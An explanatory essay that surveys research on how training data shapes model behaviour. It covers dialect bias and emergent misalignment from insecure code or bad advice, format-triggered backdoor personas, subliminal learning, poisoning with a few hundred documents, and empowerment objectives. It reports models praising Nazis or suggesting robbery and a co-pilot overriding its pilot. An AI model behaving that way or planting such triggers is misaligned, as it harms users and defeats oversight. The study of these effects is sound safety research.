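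The design also can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of other changes, including the looser filter and longer training. The large LAION-400M model trained on 12.8 billion examples over 32 passes through its data, while the large LAION-2B-en model trained on about 32 billion, judging by its name. The smaller models differed in much the same way, so longer training could explain the split only if it affects large and small models differently. The 14 models are also not all independent experiments, because some are the same run saved after 31 and 32 passes. The large architecture had only one run per dataset.

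The scoring method can also turn a small change into a large one. If $c_j$ is the similarity between a face and description $j$, the model gives that description the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{100 c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100 c_k}}$$

A similarity advantage of 0.01 makes one description about 2.7 ($e^1$) times as probable as another, and an advantage of 0.03 makes it about 20 times as probable. A slight shift in similarity can therefore change the top label for most of a group. The wording also matters, because people seldom describe a portrait as a photo of a human being. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different label, sentence or architecture could reverse the results.

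In the paper, the large models' "criminal" rates were 77% for Black faces, 71% for Latin, 61% for White and 28% for Asian. The high rate for White faces suggests that part of the increase came from forcing the models to choose between odd descriptions. That is a weaker explanation for the differences between groups, since the models had the same options for every group.

### How 90% becomes 100%

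A dataset can also disadvantage a group without containing anything hateful. Suppose 90% of a model's training labels come from group A and 10% from group B. Everyone in A says a pupil may call a teacher by her first name, and everyone in B says the pupil may not. If nothing in the data indicates who is asking, the model learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.9. If it always outputs the most likely answer, everyone gets a "yes", including members of B.

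More data of the same kind makes this outcome more certain. B has a majority 2.8% of the time with three randomly chosen labels, 0.03% of the time with 11, and effectively never with a million.

Training for accuracy rewards a model for leaving out B. Always answering yes matches the asker's view 90% of the time. If the model instead gave each answer as often as that answer appears in the data, it would match only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of the time. Chatbots often sample their answers using a setting called temperature, $T$, which makes each answer's probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its original probability. At $T = 1$ the model answers yes 90% of the time, but at $T = 0.5$ this becomes $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01)$, or 98.8%.

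Bias amplification within one training run works in a similar way. Imagine that two thirds of the cooks in a set of kitchen photographs are women. A captioning model correctly identifies the cook's gender in 60% of the pictures. In the other 40%, it always writes "woman" because that is more likely to be right. It therefore writes "woman" for $0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4$, or 80%, of the pictures. More photographs with the same proportions would not correct this, but clearer pictures, more photographs of men cooking or the option to write "person" would help. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hendricks and colleagues which found that captioning models exaggerate race and gender bias. The exaggeration can grow if later models train on such captions.

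### Weights, context and who gets asked

One possible remedy is to reweight the examples, so that each label from B counts $w$ times. B's share of the total weight becomes

$$\frac{0.1w}{0.9 + 0.1w}$$

which reaches one half at $w = 9$. With a lower weight the model still says yes to everybody, and with a higher one it says no to everybody. Reweighting makes sense when the sample misrepresents the population the system will serve, for example because B makes up 60% of its users. It can't give each group its own answer.

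Giving some labels large weights also makes estimates less precise. The equivalent number of equally weighted labels is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 900 labels have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 9, this is $1800^2/9000 = 360$, so the 1,000 labels estimate an average about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones.

A model can serve both groups by using context. If the user mentions the country where the school is, and the training data link countries to customs, the model can answer yes in one place and no in another. Weaker cues help less. Suppose a spelling appears in 60% of B's messages and 5% of A's. Because it is 12 times as common in B, it raises the odds that the writer belongs to B from 1:9 to 12:9, so the model should say no when it sees that spelling. It then gives 60% of B and 95% of A their own group's answer, which raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. More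 data can help here, because the model has to learn which cues go with which customs. But the 5% of A who use the spelling now get B's answer, and a cue that was only three times as common in B would not change the model's answers.

Stratified collection fixes in advance how many people from each group to ask. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 people from B, and on a question that divides each group evenly, the standard error for B's share would be 5 percentage points. Asking 500 people from each group would reduce this to 2.2 points, while raising A's from 1.7 to 2.2. The larger sample matters most when a group has internal disagreements that a small one would miss. The developer must still decide whether to combine the groups' answers or keep them separate.

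A dataset can cover many countries and still be unbalanced. A developer who pooled all the Moral Machine's decisions, for example, would have a very precise estimate of an average that mostly reflects Western respondents.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A model that adapts to cues about its users can also use those cues to stereotype them. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. The researchers gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Many were pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to words such as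 "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer.

None of these prompts mentioned race. When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its strongest associations were all positive, including "passionate" and "intelligent", but its strongest associations with writers of African American English were all negative, including "suspicious" and "aggressive". The prejudice also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the defendant's own words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When defendants were described as murderers, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

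Hofmann and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 that differed in size but had the same training data. Larger versions showed less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice. The study did not vary the amount of data, so this is evidence about model size.

To test the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been trained with it. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the favourability of overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers argue that developers filter out and train against open racism because they recognise it, but have no such measures against dialect prejudice.

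Some steps in data preparation may worsen bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a finding by Deas and colleagues that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training corpora, and that quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. A larger crawl with the same filters would leave the imbalance in place. The paper also cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models often scored standard English higher, so preference training could reinforce dialect prejudice.

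### Dialect tests on newer models

Later tests confirm that models still respond to dialect, though not always to the speaker's disadvantage. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated tweets in African American English lower for intelligence and politeness and higher for aggression. The gap generally widened, though not for some Llama variants, when a model rated both dialect versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants.

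Naming the dialect widened the gap further, even though models in the earlier study responded more favourably when race was explicit. The results may differ because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about the text. A model may have learned to give positive descriptions of African Americans without learning to respond as favourably to the way some of them write.

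Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English. The prompts presented the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, the researchers calculated

$$q = \log p(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \log p(\text{adjective} \mid \text{standard American})$$

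with an adjustment for the adjective's length. For African American English, $q$ averaged 0.154 for negative adjectives and −0.117 for positive ones. Since $e^{0.154} \approx 1.17$ and $e^{-0.117} \approx 0.89$, the models considered negative descriptions about 17% more likely and positive ones about 11% less likely.

These effects are small. To check how much $q$ changes for trivial reasons, the researchers replaced the sentences with preferences such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the changes this produced. The evidence of prejudice is weaker still for Nigerian Pidgin, where positive adjectives also became more likely. In the roommate prompts, "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a coherent stereotype. But "foreign" more than doubled in probability for a Pidgin-speaking neighbour.

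A much smaller test, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), used 15 pairs of sentences. When Claude Haiku had to choose between "janitor" and "software engineer", it chose "janitor" for 14 speakers of African American English and 8 speakers of standard English. The study ran eight kinds of prompt on three models, so one large gap among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

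Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black. When the request was in African American English or Singapore English, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but more negative, particularly on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training teaches models to react to explicit identity words but not to implicit signals. They used only one prompt template for each dialect, so the template's wording may have caused some of the effect.

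### When broader data reduces bias

More data can also reduce measured bias, as it did for the "criminal" labels in the smaller OpenCLIP models. The extra data changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change reduced the bias.

Careful data selection may prevent some failures and leave others. *DataComp* (2023) describes models trained on filtered web images with blurred faces. The models labelled human faces as non-human at most 0.1% of the time in any group, but on one test they classified between 17% and 21% of Black, East Asian and Southeast Asian men as women.

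Better representation of dialects in training data might reduce bias against them, but the evidence from Abdullah and Orji is limited. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly, and found that dialects with higher perplexity attracted more negative adjectives. Nigerian Standard English had the lowest perplexity of the four varieties and attracted fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. The correlation was 0.92, but the averages for the four dialects alone reproduce it, and four points are too few to establish a general relationship. The American sentences also came from tweets, while a language model wrote the Nigerian ones, so formality may explain part of the difference.

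The earlier results on model size are also evidence against a simple link between more data and less bias. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. More text in a dialect may help a model understand it, but some of that text mocks its speakers, and a model can learn from the mockery too.

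Kondapally and colleagues targeted the prejudice directly by training models to give a tweet in African American English the same scores they had given its standard English version. This reduced the average gap between the versions on several traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when they saw both versions together. The training examples used separate ratings, so the side-by-side test was partly out of distribution.

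Even a small amount of data can help when the people concerned collect it. Birhane and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who trained image generators on a small set of pictures and descriptions from residents of several countries. Human raters judged the results for offensiveness, stereotypes and cultural representativeness. As the generators improved on these ratings, their CLIP similarity scores got worse. LAION's builders used the same kind of score to decide which images to keep, so such a filter might discard some of the most helpful pictures.

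## Small datasets that change behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them. Afterwards, the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Its answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the original researchers. The original team called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

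The rate of bad answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). The model also differed from one that has simply lost its safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that affected models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

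### Intent and the kind of data

Two control datasets helped to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The assistant's words were identical in the second control and the original insecure-code dataset, so the difference in behaviour must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's motives.

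Training on the teaching version could still lead to misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the later GPT-4.1 on it, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI reproduced the original effect and extended it to bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment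 than blatant ones, so removing only the obviously bad answers could leave the more harmful ones behind.

The effect is less reliable in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on 5,400 examples of insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only the two instruction-trained models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but this is a weaker test of breadth because many of the test questions were also about harm and safety. The effect increased with model size for both code (a correlation of 0.67) and medical advice (0.90). Larger models may learn more from the same examples, including unintended lessons.

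### How few examples are enough

A few hundred training examples can be enough to make a model misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's test answers were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) produced a slightly higher rate, while training on a random 1% had little effect.

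The researchers then estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model's parameters with the change that would make harmful test answers more likely. The more closely the two changes pointed in the same direction, the higher the example's score. Retraining the model on selected examples confirmed that the scores were informative. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the data they chose. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

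So within this dataset, having fewer bad examples could make the model worse. The researchers' scores predicted an example's influence better than a standard classifier of harmful text did, so the examples that look worst do not always do the most damage. The most influential examples also differed between models, and the scores worked best for the model that produced them.

### The persona explanation

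The leading explanation is that bad examples shift the model towards one of the harmful characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. In an interview by Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, argues that training on insecure code pushes the model to change its assistant's character. An assistant that is malicious when writing Python but kind otherwise would fit the examples, but such a character hardly ever appears in pretraining text. Generally malicious characters appear much more often, so training may be more likely to produce one. Evans adds that researchers do not yet have a full explanation.

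A model can identify a character from a few clues and adopt that identity. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers about matters such as a favourite composer. These 90 examples made up 2.9% of the data, and all of them asked for the answer in a distinctive format. Each answer was harmless, so a filter that checked them one at a time would not have flagged any of them, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. When a later prompt requested the same format, the model said its name was Hitler about 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. Without the format, it behaved normally.

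Evidence from inside models also supports the persona account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features. Among the 2.1 million features they found in GPT-4o, the one that most strongly controlled misalignment activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers also wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

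In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in a 27-billion-parameter model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers.

These interventions show that such features can produce the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works only through them. In Vetter and colleagues' study, the features that changed most during fine-tuning were not the ones with the strongest effect when adjusted directly. Weakening the strongest features in two of the models also failed to correct misalignment across all the fields tested.

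The same team searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as requests and answers. Training on stories about villains apparently has less effect than training on a villain's replies in the assistant's role, although the language model's writing style may also matter.

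### Rival explanations

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. Besides the persona account, it identifies explanations based on the intent or context that the data imply, and explanations based on the training process. The first kind is compatible with the persona account, since a model could infer from the implied intent which character to imitate.

Schreiber and Goldstein favour overtraining as an explanation. In five of the seven training runs where code caused misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the intended coding skill. The model seemed to learn the narrow task first and generalise later. Early stopping did not work for medical advice, where misalignment always appeared before the model had learned 90% of the task. Overtraining may therefore explain much of the result for insecure code, but it is a poor general explanation.

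Another possibility is that the model learns to perform a kind of task badly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples of four tasks (advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries) in three fields (medicine, finance and sport). Misalignment spread easily from one field to another, but less evenly between tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write a harmful medical summary. A single persona that behaved equally badly everywhere would not produce this pattern.

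Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment varied between questions. The model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted this variation, so the misalignment depends on the model's earlier training as well as the new examples.

### Good behaviour from narrow examples

Training a model to respond well to one kind of harmful request can also improve its responses to other kinds. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to over 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 good responses to requests about either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful copy gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage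 points less often on a test covering many kinds of harm. The copies also improved on a category of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data.

Variety still helped. Copies trained on 500 safety examples from many categories were safer than copies trained on 500 from one category. The safety test rewards refusals, so a general habit of refusing could explain part of the improvement. But the researchers also found that the copies had learned more specific values. The good responses followed four sets of principles, one consequentialist and another based on duties. Even after narrow training, copies trained on the consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about absolute duties.

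Small amounts of good data can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code. Askin and colleagues found that good examples of almost any task restored good behaviour in their models.

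In a preliminary experiment posted on a forum, researchers tried to improve a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been deliberately made worse. They trained it on about 6,000 good answers to bioethics questions. The average alignment score that a judging model gave its answers on environmental policy then rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. The answers also became more coherent, so the higher score may reflect better writing more than better values. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed.

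Evans expects training on narrow examples of good behaviour to generalise, but sees a practical difference between good and bad behaviour. A model can be bad in many ways, almost all of them a problem, whereas developers want a very specific kind of good behaviour and want it to be extremely reliable. If a billion people use a chatbot, a serious failure that affects one user in a thousand would reach a million people. A few hundred examples may improve behaviour broadly without making it nearly reliable enough.

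### Traits hidden in neutral text

A model can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal.

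The effect is strongest when both models start from the same parameters, and a little algebra suggests why. Suppose the teacher's preference comes from a small parameter change $\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small parameter changes affect the model's output on number sequences. The teacher's numbers then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

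$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the preference has no effect on the numbers. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same $J$ does not describe both. Even with a shared starting point, the argument does not guarantee that the student will acquire the preference itself.

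Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines how complex a change it can make. In one test, a student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and only 10.3% after training at rank 512. At rank 32, removing the introductory instructions used in training reduced the rate to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

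Their conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA may be too strong. Evans reports similar effects in tiny neural networks, and Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, though OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method. Askin and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all the training text and a misaligned teacher only scores the words. But they also used LoRA, so their experiments don't settle whether the effect depends on it. For a developer training on another model's output, removing visibly bad text may not be enough if that model is misaligned.

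### Why clean data may not dilute bad data

A common remedy for a few bad examples is to add many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 25.0% with that mixture and only slightly lower, at 22.3%, when insecure code made up 20%.

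In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved normally when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person said they were bored on a fishing trip.

The odds calculation for the cheese examples also applies here. Suppose an ideal learner is choosing between an assistant that is good everywhere and one that is bad only when writing code. Helpful conversations leave the odds unchanged, because both assistants would produce them equally often. If each insecure answer is ten times as probable from the second assistant, eight such answers turn odds of a million to one against that assistant into 100 to one in its favour, however many helpful conversations the mixture contains. The helpful conversations rule out an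 assistant that is bad everywhere, which is why the model passes ordinary tests.

Later training on clean data, in this case 10,000 helpful conversations, reduced GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding prompt to 0.41%, though the original model's rate was zero.

In pretraining, the number of bad examples can also matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in particular circumstances, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiments do not establish whether the number would stay about the same for much larger models or for more complex behaviour such as deception.

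Adding clean data can dilute random errors but leave a consistent pattern intact in situations the clean data do not cover. Clean examples of the same situation are more useful because they contradict the pattern directly. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure answers to similar requests, keeping the total at 6,000 examples, GPT-4o showed no misalignment on their tests until about three quarters of the code was insecure. For health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad. An internal feature linked to morally questionable characters became more active when 5% of the examples were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the model's answers.

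## Objectives based on human empowerment

The training methods described so far use examples, such as web text, demonstrations or human comparisons, to define good conduct. A developer could instead specify a general objective and use data only to work out how to achieve it. One candidate is human empowerment. An assistant with this objective tries to increase how much a person's actions can influence the future, without knowing what the person wants to do with that influence. Some work on systems that refine their own values uses a related aim called Collective Agency, but the proposals in this section define empowerment mathematically.

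### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 by borrowing from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions $A$ as the signal sent and the later state of the world $S'$ as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I(A; S')$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions.

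Suppose a person on a grid can step north, south, east or west. In the middle of the floor, the four steps lead to four different squares, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, walls block two of the steps and leave her where she is, so there are only three possible outcomes and her empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. She reaches this figure by making the three outcomes equally likely. If she chose all four steps equally often, she would stay in the corner half the time and the mutual information would be only 1.5 bits.

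Actions add to empowerment only if they affect what happens. A reliable light switch gives 1 bit of empowerment, one that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten gives 0.53 bits, and one that works at random gives none. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead one looks. Two steps from the middle of a large grid can lead to nine squares, which gives 3.17 bits.

An assistant can raise a person's empowerment by, for example, moving a box out of a corridor. Most practical methods measure *effective* empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves instead of the maximum over all the ways they could behave.

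### The case for options and the case against

The usual way to build a helpful assistant is to have it infer the person's goal first. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give several reasons why this is difficult. People may act in ways that don't serve their goals, not know what they want, or change their minds. An assistant that pursues a wrong guess can also do harm. But a robot can help without knowing the person's goal, for example by clearing a corridor that leads to both the kitchen and the front door.

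Salge and Polani discussed this approach in depth for a single person in 2017. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has since argued that human empowerment is almost all that a safe AI needs to pursue. His argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different long-term goals call for the same intermediate steps. Knowledge, health and wealth help with nearly any plan, so an AI that secures them for people would be doing what they want without a detailed model of their values. Cannell adds that the values that depart most from empowerment are most likely to change over time, so locking a mistaken version of them into a powerful system could be disastrous.

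Myers and colleagues support part of this argument with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a person's effective empowerment added up over time, $J$ the average reward she obtains across many possible goals, and $\beta$ a measure of how reliably she chooses better actions. If the calculation looks far enough ahead,

$$J \geq \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

More empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward, according to a theorem that assumes a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that every state can be reached. People's actual goals are not spread evenly. For example, access to a flooded cellar adds to a person's options, but few people want to go into one. The guarantee also covers only the average across possible goals, so an assistant could satisfy it and still serve a person's actual goal badly.

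Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that people don't only want options. They also want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. An AI that cared only about empowerment would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might also brainwash someone into wanting more power, since she would then acquire more resources for the rest of her life. Byrnes also points out that the values Cannell expects to drift are the ones that determine whether a distant future is any good. He compares his views with Cannell's more generally in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*.

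Cannell accepts that his objective favours saving over spending. He suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as people, so that it values the near future as much as they do, and using learned human values for short-term matters. He replies to the concern about brainwashing that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for them more efficiently than it could turn them into better earners.

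The reply about brainwashing is weak because it makes the act inefficient rather than wrong, and it fails wherever changing a person is easier. The concession about short-term values is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original appeal, because a developer who needs learned values for the short term again needs data about what people value, with all the errors such data contain.

This conflict arose in an early experiment by Du and colleagues (2020), who trained an AI co-pilot to help people land a spacecraft in a simple video game. The reward combined the game's score and the pilot's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight, the co-pilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can go in many directions while one on the ground has few options. Cannell attributes this to the game's short horizon, arguing that if fuel were limited and the pilot had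 years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve more options than hovering. That is probably right for this game, but people also make choices that they intend to be final.

### What data can estimate

An assistant has to estimate what a person's actions lead to before it can calculate her empowerment. If it uses effective empowerment, it also has to estimate how she is likely to act. More observations improve both estimates, provided the observations cover the relevant situations.

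Too few observations can make people look more empowered than they are. Suppose the assistant counts how often each outcome follows each action. Even if the actions make no difference, the counts will vary by chance, and the estimated mutual information will be above zero. Multiplying this estimate by twice the number of observations gives a standard statistic for testing whether two things are related. When they are unrelated, its average is about $(|A|-1)(|S|-1)$, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of possible actions and outcomes. With $n$ observations, the estimate is therefore too high by roughly

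$$\frac{(|A|-1)(|S|-1)}{2n} \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The same approximation works for any noisy channel in which every action can lead to every outcome. (If each action has one fixed outcome, the error usually runs the other way, because some outcomes may not have appeared yet.)

With four actions and nine outcomes, 100 observations give an excess of 0.12 nats, or 0.17 bits. With 10,000 observations, the excess falls to 0.0017 bits. The bias matters more when an assistant maximises the estimate. The assistant might lead someone away from a familiar room where she has 0.1 bits of real control and into a chaotic one where she has none, because it has seen the chaotic room only 100 times. This is sampling error, so more observations would correct it.

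A badly chosen objective causes systematic error that more observations would not correct. The developer has to choose whose options count and over what time horizon. Boarding a submarine leaves a tourist with almost no options for the next two hours but hardly affects her options over the next ten years, so an assistant might stop her or buy her ticket, depending on the horizon.

Observations also don't show whether options are the right thing to increase. Suppose a machine scrambles a person's keystrokes with a secret cipher and uses the result to decide her city's future. The channel capacity is very high because different keystrokes lead to different futures, but she can't tell which keys lead to which future. A more accurate estimate of the capacity would only confirm that it is high.

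### From grid worlds to programming assistants

Early methods could handle only very simple environments. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. Myers and colleagues developed a method that works in more complex settings and considers what the person is likely to do. It looks at a future state $s^+$ a random number of steps ahead and averages

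$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the current state and $a$ is the person's action. The ratio is large when the action makes that future much more likely than it would otherwise be. The assistant doesn't need to model these probabilities directly. It learns numerical summaries of states and actions by contrastive training, in which a network learns to pick the future that really followed an action from among unrelated ones. How well it does this indicates how much the action influenced the future.

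The 2024 method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The formula still requires a choice of horizon, which is set through the discount factor. A factor of 0.9 gives an average horizon of about ten steps, and 0.99 gives about a hundred.

Several of the same researchers then applied the idea to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants that suggest the next piece of code as someone writes a program. Existing assistants often write a large block of code containing a mistake, which the user then has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

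Their method, called Empower, identifies routine code by how easy it is to predict. It cuts an existing program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the rest is, given only the code so far. It then finds the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold set by the developer. The assistant trains to write that continuation and then stop. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. With $\eta = 4$, about 6% is enough.

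Empower links predictability to empowerment through an inequality. The mutual information between a programmer's next token and the later program can't exceed the entropy of that token, which measures how unpredictable it is. If the next token is easy to guess, typing it gives the programmer little influence, and the programmer loses little if the assistant types it instead. But a token that is hard to guess doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. The choice between the variable names "total" and "result" may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Empower measures how predictable code is to a language model, so it is only a rough guide to how much control the programmer has.

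Eighteen people tested the method. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
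| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants preferred the assistant that interrupted and wrote less, although they still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. At these rates, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other model. The comparison can't show whether the empowerment idea mattered, because any training towards fewer, shorter suggestions might have pleased people as much.

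Simulations provide some evidence that length was not the whole explanation. Ellis and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B play the programmer on 554 problems and compared Empower with models trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. The Llama assistant trained with Empower led to more than twice as many correct programs as the strongest alternative. Gemma had also written the training programs, which could have favoured an assistant trained to predict them. However, Empower still led to more correct programs when a different model played the programmer.

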